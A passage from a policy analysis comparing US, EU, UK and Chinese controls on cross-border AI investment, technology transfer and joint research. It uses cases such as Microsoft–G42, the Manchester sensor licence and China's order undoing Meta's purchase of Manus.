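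The case for blocking new laboratories is stronger than the case for closing existing ones, because closing a laboratory releases its trained staff to other employers. Blocking a new one still brings only a modest benefit where Chinese companies can already give staff similar training. A rule could reasonably stop an American firm from building a new team in China to train its most advanced models, but the same reasoning doesn't support banning the scratch detector in Suzhou.

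### Microsoft and G42

Microsoft's investment in G42 shows how a government can attach conditions to an investment abroad without an outbound rule. On April 16, 2024, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in the Abu Dhabi AI group for a minority stake and that Brad Smith would join G42's board. G42 would run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. The US outbound rule was still a draft, and it would not have covered the United Arab Emirates as a country of concern.

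G42's Chinese ties were also the concern here. G42 said in February 2024 that it had sold its stakes in Chinese companies. The New York Times reported that G42 then agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations, under security terms the companies had negotiated with the US government. Microsoft described the result as a binding agreement with assurances to both governments.

Part of the enforcement is private. Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could seek financial penalties against G42 through arbitration in London if it broke its commitments. This gives Microsoft a remedy outside the Emirati courts, but relies on Microsoft to act against a company in which it has invested $1.5 billion. In July 2024, two Republican House committee chairmen, Michael McCaul and John Moolenaar, asked the White House for an intelligence assessment of G42's ties to China before the deal went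 further.

The US government had leverage because Microsoft needed export licences to put advanced AI chips in the Emirates. Axios reported in December 2024 that the Commerce Department had approved chips for a Microsoft-run facility, on condition that it bar people from countries under US arms embargoes and from organizations on the Entity List. Microsoft said in November 2025 that its licences under the Biden administration had let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the country. Licences granted that September allowed the equivalent of another 60,400.

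These conditions are easier to enforce than promises from a start-up in Shanghai would be, because Microsoft runs the cloud service and can cut off access, and the Commerce Department can refuse the next licence. A venture fund that has already paid for its shares and given its advice has nothing comparable to withhold. The conditions also depend on G42 continuing to value American chips more than Chinese partners.

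## Europe: monitoring outbound investment, screening inbound

The European Union does not ban investment in foreign AI companies. Its executive, the European Commission, has asked the 27 member states to find out what their investors do abroad, and the EU has passed a binding law on foreign investment within its borders. The United Kingdom relies on a single law, written mainly for inbound deals, which the government can also use to stop some technology from leaving the country.

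### What the Commission asked states to review

The European Commission issued *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2025/63* on January 15, 2025, thirteen days after the US outbound rule took effect. EU recommendations are not legally binding. The Commission wanted to gather information first because a group of national experts had confirmed that member states did not systematically collect data on individual outbound deals or check them for security risks. White & Case's *EU Commission Recommends Review of Outbound Investments* describes the recommended review as a "prudent step" towards a possible binding system.

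The Commission limited the AI part of the review to generative systems, which produce text, images or other content. The review covers such a system if its training took more than 10^25 operations, if its developer trained it in significant part on biological or genomic data, or if its developer designed it for biotechnology, space or defence.

The EU's compute threshold matches the one for a ban under the US 2025 rule, but the EU has no lower threshold for reporting. DeepSeek-V3 falls below the EU threshold, so its compute would not bring a European fund's purchase of private shares in DeepSeek under the review, while an American fund would have to report the same purchase. The review would probably not have covered a European who bought Amidi's stake in the robotics company Noematrix either, since the EU list has no test for robot control.

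The word "generative" leaves a larger gap. Software that finds tanks in satellite images classifies images rather than generating them, so on a literal reading it falls outside the AI part of the review, even if its developer built it for an army. The US rule bans investment in such a developer.

The semiconductor list is much wider. It covers design, design software, fabrication, packaging, testing, production equipment and materials such as wafers and specialty chemicals. It sets no minimum level of sophistication, so the review covers a stake in a maker of simple power chips for cars. The quantum list covers computing, communications and sensing.

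The Commission asked states to look at these kinds of deal:

- purchases of a company, or of a stake that gives the investor a real say in its management
- mergers
- contractual transfers of assets, including intellectual property and know-how, that a business needs in order to operate
- new subsidiaries and branches
- joint ventures
- venture capital that comes with intangible benefits, if the investor has expertise or earlier investments in the listed technologies

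Bank loans and small stakes bought only for a financial return are exempt. Deals made through a foreign holding company or an existing subsidiary are covered, and so are assets that a company moves abroad gradually.

The Commission had planned to go further. Laprévote, Novak and colleagues (2025), in *The EU Commission Urges Member States to Review Outbound Investments*, point out that its White Paper of January 2024 also mentioned biotechnology, research cooperation and the recruitment of specialists. The final list includes none of these, so joint research is left to the separate rules for universities. The White Paper would also have covered deals going back to 2019, whereas the Recommendation covers deals that are new, in progress or completed since January 1, 2021, and earlier ones only if a member state finds them particularly worrying.

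Every country outside the EU counts as a destination. This avoids naming China and should catch deals that reach China through a third country, but it makes the task very large. EU investors held €9.48 trillion of direct investment outside the bloc at the end of 2025, almost half of it in the United States and the United Kingdom, according to The Brussels Times' *EU investors pull €220b from global markets as foreign investment dwindles* (2026). The Commission therefore lets member states prioritise riskier countries, taking into account those countries' past behaviour, such as violations of the UN Charter.

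### What states had to collect, and by when

For each deal, the Commission wanted to know the parties and their ultimate owners, the value of the investment and the voting rights it brings, the technology involved and the date. It also asked about earlier deals by the same parties, public funding the investor had received, and any contract terms on joint research, licences or the movement of key staff. The US notification form concentrates on the deal and the target, so European officials could learn more than their US counterparts about how knowledge is transferred, because they ask about staff.

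States could choose whether to make reporting mandatory or voluntary. Voluntary reporting costs little to run, but investors with sensitive deals have the least reason to report them, so a state that received only a few reports of harmless deals could not conclude that its investors had made no sensitive ones.

Officials were then to assess the deals one by one, starting with those most likely to do serious damage. The Commission listed several factors to consider, including how mature the technology is, who might misuse it, and whether the destination country already has it. The US rule does not use this last factor to sort deals into prohibited and notifiable ones. The factor matters because an investor who helps a Chinese company do what ten of its competitors already do adds little to China's abilities. But judging it takes technical knowledge of foreign industries, which officials in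 a small member state may lack.

Looking back to 2021 also lets officials check what happened to a company in the years after a European invested in it, which they cannot do with new notifications.

States had until March 15, 2025 to name a contact point, until July 15, 2025 to report on their progress, and until June 30, 2026 to send a full report to the Commission and the other member states. These reports were to include the risks they had found. Under the Recommendation, no one had to publish the reports, and governments were to classify sensitive data where necessary. Investors and outside researchers therefore have no guarantee of learning what the states found. Laprévote and colleagues expected no further policy decision before the second half of 2026, and in early December 2026 there was still no EU-wide ban.

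### Why the EU has no ban

The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. The Commission can propose trade and market rules that touch on security, but it can't bar a German fund on security grounds from buying shares in a Chinese company.

The treaties also protect the free movement of capital, including capital that leaves the EU. Wolters Kluwer's *EU Commission's New Outbound Investment Recommendation* warns that even the present approach may undermine this freedom. Governments can restrict it for public security, but they must show a genuine and sufficiently serious threat. An EU-wide ban might need every government's consent, because the treaties require unanimity for measures that reverse the liberalization of capital flows to countries outside the EU.

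The lack of data is therefore a legal problem as well as a practical one, because a government that doesn't know which deals its investors make would struggle to prove in court that those deals pose a threat. President Biden faced less of an obstacle in 2023, since US emergency powers let him act on a general finding about China's strategy.

Many businesses and several governments are also reluctant to accept a new control. Laprévote and colleagues describe the replies to the Commission's 2024 consultation as mixed, but supportive overall of developing a policy. The Commission says it considered those replies, and the burden on companies and officials, when it narrowed the list of technologies. The US government is pressing its allies to adopt rules like its own.

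The Commission is reasonable to gather evidence before legislating, but its method may not produce enough. If most states rely on voluntary reporting, the reports due in June 2026 will leave much of the evidence gap unfilled. Acting alone isn't a good solution for a state either, because a fund could make the same investment from a neighbouring country.

At least one national investment screening law already covers some outbound transfers. Under Italy's law, as Laprévote and colleagues explain, a company needs a full government review before it moves certain intellectual property, in fields including AI, semiconductors and quantum technology, from a group company in the EU to one outside it. A Milan software firm that wants to assign its AI patents to its subsidiary in Shanghai may therefore need approval. The rule doesn't cover a Milan fund that gives money and advice to the subsidiary's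 competitor.

### The binding law on foreign buyers

The EU has been much firmer about inbound deals. Its first screening law, from 2019, set up a system for exchanging information but did not require member states to screen investments, so investors could enter the EU's single market through states that had no screening. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026) replaces that law. It entered into force on July 16, 2026, but most of it applies only from January 17, 2028.

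From that date every member state must have a screening system. Jones Day's *Foreign Investment Screening in the EU* (2026) predicts that this requirement will change little, because all 27 already have one. Cyprus was the last to introduce its system, in April 2026. The bigger change is a common list of sectors in which foreign investors need approval before completing a deal. The list covers companies that research or develop certain kinds of AI.

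The AI definition borrows two terms from the EU's AI Act of 2024. A general-purpose model is one that can perform a wide range of tasks, such as a large language model. Such a model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities are especially powerful, which the AI Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. A foreign investor needs approval to buy into a company working on:

- general-purpose models, or systems based on them, that are suitable for developing space or defence applications
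- general-purpose models with systemic risk, or systems based on them

The words "systems based on them" could extend screening to many ordinary companies. Suppose a start-up in Lisbon sells a contract-checking tool built on a leading American language model. The start-up has never trained a large model, but on a literal reading it develops a system based on a model with systemic risk, so a Canadian buyer would need Portuguese approval. The US Treasury's 2026 proposal raises a similar difficulty with more serious consequences, because it would ban the investment, whereas Portuguese officials could approve the purchase within weeks.

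The law covers investments that give the investor real influence over the company's management, but not purely financial stakes. It also covers purchases through an EU subsidiary that a foreign investor controls, so a Chinese group can't avoid it by buying a Dutch AI company through a subsidiary in Luxembourg. A foreign company that sets up a new laboratory in the EU needs no approval under the common rules, although each state may require it. A Chinese company could open an AI laboratory and hire local researchers in a state that doesn't screen such projects, but it would need approval to buy a start-up that employed the same people.

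The state where the target is based runs the review. Its officials have 45 calendar days to decide whether the deal needs a deeper investigation. They must inform the other states and the Commission about certain riskier deals, such as those where a foreign government controls the buyer. Other states can then send comments, and the Commission can issue an opinion. The host state has to consider these and explain any disagreement, but it makes the decision itself, so France could approve the sale of a French AI company even if the Commission objected.

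If the host state finds a likely threat, it can approve the deal on conditions, such as limits on the investor's voting rights or access to sensitive technology. It may block or undo the deal only if nothing milder would work. Officials must consider whether the investor is likely to help a foreign country's military and whether foreign law could force it to share information with intelligence services. China has such laws, but the screening law names no countries and may not discriminate between those outside the EU.

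The Commission's sixth annual screening report, from October 2026, covers 2025, when the old rules applied. Gide's *Foreign Investment Control in France and in the European Union* summarizes its figures. National authorities handled 4,773 cases, 52 percent more than the 3,136 in 2024. Of the cases they formally screened, they cleared 87 percent without conditions and 9 percent with them, and prohibited about 1 percent. Investors withdrew the remaining 3 percent.

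The rise in cases is weak evidence of how strict governments have become. Bulgaria and Ireland started screening in 2025, and the outcomes hardly changed. The 2024 total is also a poor baseline because Sweden's first full year of screening produced many filings about harmless deals, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*. Practice also varies between countries. France attached conditions to 49 percent of the deals it found to be within its rules in 2025. All these figures cover every sector, so they don't show how often governments intervened in AI deals.

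### How the UK Act reaches outward deals

The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 took effect on January 4, 2022. A buyer must get approval before it acquires more than 25 percent of a company that does certain work in sensitive fields, including AI, advanced robotics and computing hardware. This applies to both British and foreign buyers, and a deal completed without the required approval is void. Ministers can also call in for review many deals that did not need prior approval, up to five years after completion, if they reasonably suspect a risk to national security.

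Most deals pass quickly. The government cleared 95.6 percent of the notifications it reviewed without further action during the period covered by its latest annual report, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026).

The Act is unusual because it covers assets as well as companies. Assets include land, equipment, and "ideas, information or techniques" with economic value, such as source code, algorithms and trade secrets. Someone acquires control of an asset when they become able to use it, or to use it more than before, so a licence can be enough. The buyer can be anywhere in the world. The Act covers intangible assets, and assets located abroad, only if they have a link to the UK, such as being used in a British business. Notifying the government of an asset purchase is voluntary, but companies can do so to avoid a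 later intervention.

The government confirmed in 2024 guidance that this power can apply to outward investment. Suppose a Cambridge company forms a joint venture in Shenzhen and contributes its chip designs. The venture gains the use of those designs, so a minister can call in the transfer, attach conditions or block it. AMD's defence against CFIUS was that no foreign person had gained control of an American business. That would not have been enough under the British Act, because handing over the designs can itself count as the acquisition.

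The Act doesn't apply when a London fund provides only money and advice to a Beijing start-up with no business in the UK, which is the kind of deal the US wrote its outbound rule to address.

### The Manchester licence

On July 20, 2022, Business Secretary Kwasi Kwarteng used the Act to block a deal for the first time. The University of Manchester had agreed to license two vision sensors, SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7, to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology Company. Each pixel in a SCAMP sensor has its own small processor, so the chip can detect edges or movement and pass on only the result, whereas an ordinary digital camera sends whole images to a separate processor. The SCAMP design saves time and power, which is useful in small robots and drones.

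The licence would have let the Chinese company develop, make and sell products using the technology. The government said the sensors had both civilian and military uses, and the technology could help build defence or technological capabilities that might threaten British security. Its brief public notice gave no evidence that the company had military customers.

The university's engineers had already published papers about the sensors, so the basic idea was public. Blocking the licence denied the company the right to use the university's intellectual property, along with any unpublished designs and help that would have come with the licence. How much this delayed similar work in China is unknown.

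Neither of the other systems would clearly have covered the licence. The US outbound rule doesn't cover licences, so an American university would have needed permission only if export controls listed the technology. The EU Recommendation counts sensors as semiconductors and mentions transfers of intellectual property, but only when they are an identifiable part of a business that an EU investor carries on abroad. A university that collects royalties from an independent Chinese company probably doesn't fit that description. Even if it did, the Recommendation wouldn't give officials the power to stop the licence.

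### Trigger, decision-maker and remedy

| | What triggers it | Who decides | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Recommendation (outbound) | An EU investor does a listed kind of deal in AI, chips or quantum technology, in any country outside the EU | Each member state chooses how to review deals | Collect information and use existing powers such as export controls |
| EU Regulation (inbound, from January 2028) | A foreign investor gains influence over an EU company in a listed sector | The state where the company is based, after considering other states' comments and the Commission's opinion | Set conditions, block the deal or undo it |
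| UK Act | Someone gains control of a company or asset linked to the UK | A government minister | Set conditions, block the deal or undo it |
| US 2025 rule (outbound) | A US person does a covered deal with a Chinese company in a listed technology | The investor classifies the deal, and the Treasury enforces the rule | Ban some deals, require reports of others, and impose fines |
| CFIUS (inbound) | A foreign person gains control of a US business, or certain rights in a sensitive one | A committee of agencies and, in rare cases, the President | Set conditions, block the deal or undo it |

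The differences are easiest to see in deals that a domestic investor, company or university might make with a Chinese partner.

| Deal | US 2025 rule | EU Recommendation | UK Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fund buys 2 percent of DeepSeek for cash | Must report it | Outside the review | Out of reach |
| A fund buys into a private maker of military image-recognition software, and advises it | Prohibited | Outside the AI list, unless the software is generative | Out of reach |
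| A company puts its AI source code into a joint venture | Allowed, notifiable or prohibited, depending on the venture's planned work | Within the review if the AI is on the list | A minister can block the transfer |
| A university licenses a vision sensor | Not covered | Probably not covered | A minister can block the licence |

The UK can act directly on transfers of knowledge, while the US outbound rule reaches them only when they accompany a covered investment. The UK's approach is less predictable, though, because almost any valuable idea can be an asset under the Act, and a university can't work out from a list of thresholds whether a minister will object to a licence.

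EU governments would find it easier to justify reviewing transfers of technology than banning investment, because a state would have to show only that a particular design or program is dangerous in the hands of a particular recipient. It would not first have to measure what all its investors do abroad. Italy already reviews some transfers within company groups. Extending such a review to independent buyers would cover a licence like Manchester's, although European funds could still offer Chinese AI companies money and advice.

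## How China reviews AI deals, and the Manus case

China reviews foreign purchases on security grounds, much as the United States does through CFIUS. In April 2026 it used this review to undo Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. A year earlier, the US Treasury had looked into another American investment in Manus.

### China's counterpart to CFIUS

The Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment took effect in January 2021. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning body, and the Ministry of Commerce lead the reviews. Zhou (2026) explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* that foreign investors have to file in advance for defence-related investments. In other important fields, such as key technologies and internet services, they have to file if they would gain control of the business.

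An investor without a majority of the shares still counts as having control if it can materially influence the company's business decisions, staff, finances or technology. An American fund with 20 percent of a start-up and a decisive say over its research would therefore have to file, at least if officials considered the technology important.

The three stages of a review can last up to 15, 30 and 60 business days. A case that goes through all three can take up to 21 weeks, or longer in special circumstances. Officials can approve the deal, attach conditions or prohibit it, and they can order the parties to undo a deal that has already closed. According to an analysis published by the legal directory Chambers, the investor can't challenge the decision before another agency or in court.

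Few bans have become public. Zhou thinks the Manus decision was probably the first reported ban on a foreign acquisition in AI under these measures. But Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* describes how companies consult officials informally before filing, then change or abandon deals that look too risky. The number of published bans is therefore a poor guide to how many deals the review stops.

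### Benchmark's investment and the Treasury's inquiry

Manus began at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, a company founded in April 2022. Its founder, Xiao Hong, added a Singaporean company in about 2023, and the group's parent company was in the Cayman Islands. In March 2025 the group released Manus, an AI agent that plans and carries out tasks such as research or building a website. The agent ran on models from other developers, including Anthropic and Alibaba.

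In April 2025, the Californian venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round for Manus, and a Benchmark partner joined its board. Press reports valued Manus at about $500 million, which the company did not confirm.

Benchmark is a US person, so the 2025 rule, then less than four months old, gave the Treasury power over its side of the deal. Other American investors publicly criticized the deal. On May 9, Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025) reported that the Treasury had asked Benchmark whether the rule covered the investment and, if not, why not. Benchmark had not notified the Treasury because its lawyers had concluded that the rule did not cover the investment.

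The lawyers gave nationality as one reason, citing the Cayman parent and employees in the United States, Singapore and Japan as well as China. This looks like the weaker argument. Registering abroad is not enough to escape the rule, and Axios' *China may crack down on "Singapore-washed" tech companies* (2026) describes Manus at the time as Chinese in everything but its Cayman domicile. Because most of its engineers were in China, the group could also have met the rule's spending tests for foreign holding companies, if its Chinese company counted as an AI developer.

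The lawyers also argued that Manus did not develop AI in the rule's sense because it was a "wrapper", a product built around other companies' models. That argument would have worked if Manus had left those models unchanged, but Semafor reported that it fine-tuned some of them. Manus could not rely on the exemption for internal fine-tuning because it sold subscriptions.

Even if this fine-tuning counted as development, Benchmark would have had a duty only if Manus also met one of the tests for compute or intended use. To apply a compute test, Benchmark might have had to decide whether to count the operations Alibaba used to train a model that Manus later fine-tuned.

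The Treasury has not announced a finding against Benchmark, and it imposed its first penalty under the programme on Amidi more than a year later. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that the inquiry had largely faded as a concern in Washington once Manus moved to Singapore. But the move can't have settled the legal question, because the rule depends on the facts at the time of the purchase, and Benchmark bought its shares before the headquarters moved.

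### The move to Singapore and the sale to Meta

Manus moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore in mid-2025. A source told Axios that Benchmark had invested on the understanding that Manus's roughly 100 employees in China would move, and that they quickly did so. Other reports say that only about 40 technical staff moved and that the company laid off most of the rest. Manus also blocked users in mainland China. In December it reported 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million.

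China had a stronger legal claim over the move itself. Its rules on technology exports and outbound investment can apply when a Chinese company gives technology, intellectual property or money to an affiliate abroad. Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026) reports that Manus obtained Beijing's approval to move. BISI's *The Manus Case and Cross-border Tech Control* cites allegations that the company transferred intellectual property to Singapore without proper approvals. Both accounts could be true if officials approved the relocation but not every transfer of code involved.

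On December 29, 2025, Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The companies did not disclose the price. Fortune (2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that it was more than $2 billion, and Axios put it at $2.5 billion.

Meta said that no Chinese ownership would remain after the purchase. This helped under US law because the 2025 rule exempts full buyouts of Chinese owners. Manus had already moved its headquarters and main business out of China, and CFIUS had no foreign buyer to review. The US government therefore had little legal ground to object. It also had little reason to, since the deal would bring a team trained in China into an American company.

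### The order to undo the purchase

China's Ministry of Commerce said on January 8, 2026 that it would assess whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on export controls, technology trade, outbound investment, data transfers and acquisitions. In March, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had interviewed two Manus executives and advised them not to leave the country. Chambers notes that this report described guidance rather than a formal exit ban, but other outlets reported that China had barred the executives from leaving. The ministry said on April 2 that it was not aware of the matter.

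On April 27 the NDRC's security review office prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it. The published decision is one sentence long and gives no reasons. It doesn't name Meta, as ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* points out.

Many lawyers had expected Beijing to use export controls, according to Geopolitechs, but those might have been hard to apply. Chambers explains that the most relevant entry in China's export catalogue covered AI interfaces and speech technology only if they were designed specifically for Chinese or minority languages. Manus had designed its agent mainly for foreign customers. A security review let officials act without showing that the catalogue covered Manus's software.

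It is less obvious how a law on investment in China could apply to the purchase of a foreign group. Chambers suggests that, because Chinese law covers indirect as well as direct investment, officials could argue that Meta was indirectly acquiring a business that had begun in Beijing and kept the same product and much of the same team. In support, Chambers cites the decision's reference to the "Manus project" as a sign that officials were looking beyond the shares of one Singaporean company.

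That wording is weak evidence. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) translates the phrase as "the Manus acquisition project", which may mean only the deal. The reconstruction is plausible, but the NDRC has not confirmed it, and Meta can't ask a Chinese court to test it.

Other governments also act against deals between foreign companies. In 2001 the European Commission blocked the merger of two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell, because of its effects on the European market. The United States required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese-founded owner, to give up control of the app's American business. But Congress published its reasons, and the Supreme Court heard the company's challenge. ByteDance could also keep a minority stake in a reorganized American business, whereas China required the parties to undo Manus's sale completely.

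Meta said it had complied with the law, but it did not fight the order. On June 11, Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that Meta had separated the two companies' data and told its staff to phase out Manus. The founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back. On August 11, Manus said it would operate independently again and delete data that certain users had generated since December 29, according to AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported that Manus was running under its original founders by early September.

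More than five months passed between the announcement of Manus's sale to Meta and the separation of the companies' data. The companies could return shares and delete files, but Meta's engineers would remember whatever they had learned from Manus in that time.

### Why moving abroad helped with only one government

Relocation changed most of the facts that matter under the US rule, but fewer of those that seem to have mattered to Chinese authorities. The NDRC gave no reasons, so the Chinese column below relies partly on interpretations by Zhou and Chambers.

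| Fact about the company | US 2025 rule | Chinese security review | Could Manus change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of registration | Counts | Not decisive | Yes |
| Headquarters and main place of business | Counts | Not decisive | Yes |
| Chinese ownership | Counts if it reaches half | Matters less than whether a foreign buyer gains control | Yes, by selling shares |
| Where the team first developed the technology | Does not count by itself | Probably counts | No |
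| What the technology does | Counts through the tests for AI development, compute and use | Officials judge how sensitive it is | Partly |

The US tests mostly apply to a company as it is on the day of the deal. The 2026 proposal would widen them, but they would still concern a company's present ties to China. Chinese reviewers seem to consider where a company's technology came from, which no later move can change.

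The two governments also wanted different things. Washington wanted to keep American money and advice away from AI companies in China, and Manus's departure largely removed that concern. Beijing saw that same departure as a loss of engineers and software, which the sale to Meta would have made hard to reverse.

China also had ways to enforce the order outside its borders. Some Manus employees had family in China, and Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers, although China bans its main platforms. A buyer with no Chinese revenue might have resisted longer, especially if the founders and their families had all been abroad.

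Singapore did not defend the company's new nationality either. On July 6, its national development minister, Chee Hong Tat, said that China's intervention had not broken Singaporean law and that a technology company's home government decides whether the company may leave, according to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026).

Analysts disagree about whether other companies should expect the same treatment. BISI considers Manus a likely outlier because of the alleged transfers and the American buyer. It says many other AI and robotics companies with Chinese links have completed foreign mergers or stock market listings without trouble. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Semafor that the sale to Meta was "quite bold". Manus had agreed to it less than six months after leaving China.

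Even so, Semafor cites a report that the Chinese AI companies Moonshot AI, StepFun and DeepRoute.ai were thinking of unwinding their overseas holding companies. Companies face pressure from both the Manus order and China's securities regulator, which the law firm Withers says is separately pushing domestic companies to list their own shares in Hong Kong rather than use an offshore parent. The safest reading for founders is that an offshore company can still raise money and serve foreign customers, but they can't count on selling it to an American technology giant.

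### The outbound investment regulation of July 2026

On June 1, 2026, five weeks after the Manus order, the State Council, China's cabinet, announced a regulation on investment abroad, which took effect on July 1. China already had ministry-level rules that required companies to register foreign investments or seek approval for them. The new regulation also requires approval for the transfer or use abroad of goods, technologies, services and related data that are subject to export controls, according to *Beijing clarifies outbound investment rules after Manus deal block* (Cheng, 2026).

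Suppose an AI company in Hangzhou opens a subsidiary in Singapore and copies its unpublished training code there. If export controls cover the code, the company needs approval to copy it, in addition to any approval the investment requires. It may need approval even if the code stays in Hangzhou and the subsidiary's engineers use it from Singapore, because the regulation covers use abroad. If the code isn't on a control list, this export requirement doesn't apply, but data security law may still restrict any important data or personal information the company sends with the code.

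The regulation also covers people. CNA's *China imposes 'national security' rules on overseas investments* (2026) describes it as a sweeping framework for influencing the flow of capital and personnel across China's borders. For an AI company, this may matter more than the rules on software, because engineers who can travel can rewrite much of the code they leave behind. China added exit controls in September 2026.

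The regulation provides for security reviews of outbound investments, penalties for violations, and countermeasures against foreign parties. According to The Business Times' *China arms itself with new outbound investment rules* (2026), Chinese officials call the measures defensive and say they would not affect normal market transactions. The officials also say the measures aim to support the "high-quality" expansion of Chinese capital overseas.

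Critics see the Manus order as an attempt to keep AI companies from leaving China. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), from the commission that advises the US Congress on economic and security relations with China, described it as a show of strength "to keep AI innovations at home". The Chambers analysis, by a Chinese disputes lawyer, largely agrees about the purpose but approves of it. It argues that China's engineers, data and cheap electricity help start-ups succeed, so their founders should not be free to move the results abroad and sell them to an American rival.

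The official description and the critics' reading can both be accurate, because the government may leave most foreign investments alone and still block deals for the few AI companies that foreign buyers want most. BISI warns that this could cut Chinese technology companies off from the American venture capital that has supported them for two decades. That would hurt China, but it is also what the US outbound rules are meant to achieve.

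### Draft export controls on 23 AI technologies

Whether a technology needs approval depends on China's export control lists. On October 16, 2026, China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to them, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover a company that deploys a restricted model overseas, but not one that lets foreigners use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. A Chinese developer could sell a bank in Singapore online access to a restricted model without a licence, but would need one to install the model on the bank's own computers.

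Technology already made public through a paper or an open-source release is exempt. Open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. A laboratory that has published a model's weights could therefore send them abroad freely, while a first release of a restricted model might still need a licence. The exemption resembles the American one. It makes sense because a government gains little by controlling the export of something anyone can download.

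The Ministry of Commerce said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. USCC called the draft a new tool in the technology competition with the United States. The rule is not final, but according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

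If these controls had applied in mid-2025, Manus might have needed a licence to move its unpublished agent software to Singapore. Officials could then have stopped the transfer before Meta made an offer, on a more specific legal ground than the one they eventually used. Much would depend on how the final list defines an agent, because Manus relied heavily on foreign models and it is unclear whether software that coordinates them would qualify.

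### A joint venture under both sets of rules

Suppose an American software company and a private Shanghai company plan to set up a joint venture in Shanghai to develop an AI agent for factories. They also plan to move part of the venture's work to Singapore later. The companies may have to deal with a different government at each step.

| Step | US rules | Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|
| The American partner takes half of the venture | Allowed, notifiable or prohibited under the 2025 rule, depending on the planned work; prohibited under the 2026 proposal | It must file first if it would gain control in an important field |
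| It sends the venture advanced AI chips or listed designs | It needs an export licence | The outbound regulation does not apply, because the technology is entering China |
| The venture moves unpublished agent software to Singapore | US export controls apply to any listed American technology in it | The venture needs approval if Chinese export controls cover the software |
| Another American company buys the venture | The buyer has to classify the deal under the outbound rule | Officials can review the sale, possibly even after a move abroad |

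The partners could not easily solve these problems by changing how much each owned. If the venture had started before 2025, the American partner would want more than half of it, to qualify for the US intracompany exception. But a majority stake counts as control under the Chinese measures and can trigger a filing. A smaller stake might avoid the Chinese filing, but the American partner would lose the exception and might have to report its next share purchase or give it up.

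The American partner can report a notifiable deal after completing it, but the Chinese filing must be made before completion, and the review may last 21 weeks or more. If the Treasury adopted its proposed ban during the review, China could approve a deal that had become illegal for the American partner.

So far, the partners can obey both governments by meeting the stricter requirement at each step or by giving up the venture. The rules would conflict directly if one government forbade what the other required. Since 2021, China has had rules that let it order Chinese companies not to comply with certain foreign laws. It first used them on May 2, 2026, when the Ministry of Commerce told Chinese entities to disregard US sanctions on five oil refiners, according to Trivium China (2026).

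That order concerned Iranian oil, but Beijing could issue a similar one about the US outbound rule. An American parent that controls a venture in Shanghai must take all reasonable steps to stop the venture from making investments that the US rule prohibits. Because the venture is a Chinese company, Beijing could forbid it to follow the parent's instructions. The parent could then face a US penalty if it let the investment proceed and Chinese countermeasures if it kept trying to stop it.

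The two governments may also block the same investments for opposite reasons. Geopolitechs cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that China was considering requiring leading AI start-ups to get government approval before accepting American money. The US government worries that such investments would help China's AI industry, while China's is concerned that they would give Americans access to sensitive Chinese technology. If both restrictions took effect, an American fund would need Chinese approval for an investment in a private AI developer that the US Treasury would also ban.

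The partners would face fewer restrictions in an ordinary customer relationship. The American company could pay to use the Shanghai company's agent through a programming interface, without buying shares or receiving the software. The US outbound rule doesn't cover such a contract, and the Chinese draft exempts this kind of access. Each company would keep its own engineers and code, so much less know-how would cross the border than in a joint venture.

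## How joint research with foreign institutions is checked

Governments check joint research with foreign institutions mainly through universities and research funders, because investment law and export controls mostly don't reach it. Two universities can build an AI system together by sharing code and data, and publish a paper on it, without either buying anything. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries.

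### Why investment law and export controls rarely apply

Joint research falls outside the 2025 rule because the partners normally don't make any of the deals it lists. A university is a US person like any company, and none of the rule's ten exceptions is for universities.

The category closest to joint research is the joint venture. The U.S. Treasury Department uses the term in its ordinary sense, in which two parties contribute capital or assets and share profits and losses. Two laboratories that each pay their own costs and write a paper together have no profits to share. When the Treasury first asked for comments on the programme in August 2023, it said it did not expect to cover research collaborations between universities, as long as they contained no element of a covered deal.

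Some university projects include a transaction that the outbound investment rule may cover. If two universities set up a company to sell their software, it can count as a joint venture. An American university that leases a building in Suzhou for a laboratory that will train large models may be making a greenfield investment. The rule exempts official US government business carried out by grantees, but the Treasury notes that merely receiving a grant does not qualify a transaction for this exemption. If the 2026 proposal keeps the greenfield test and adds no exception for universities, even a new campus in China that develops small AI models could be a prohibited investment.

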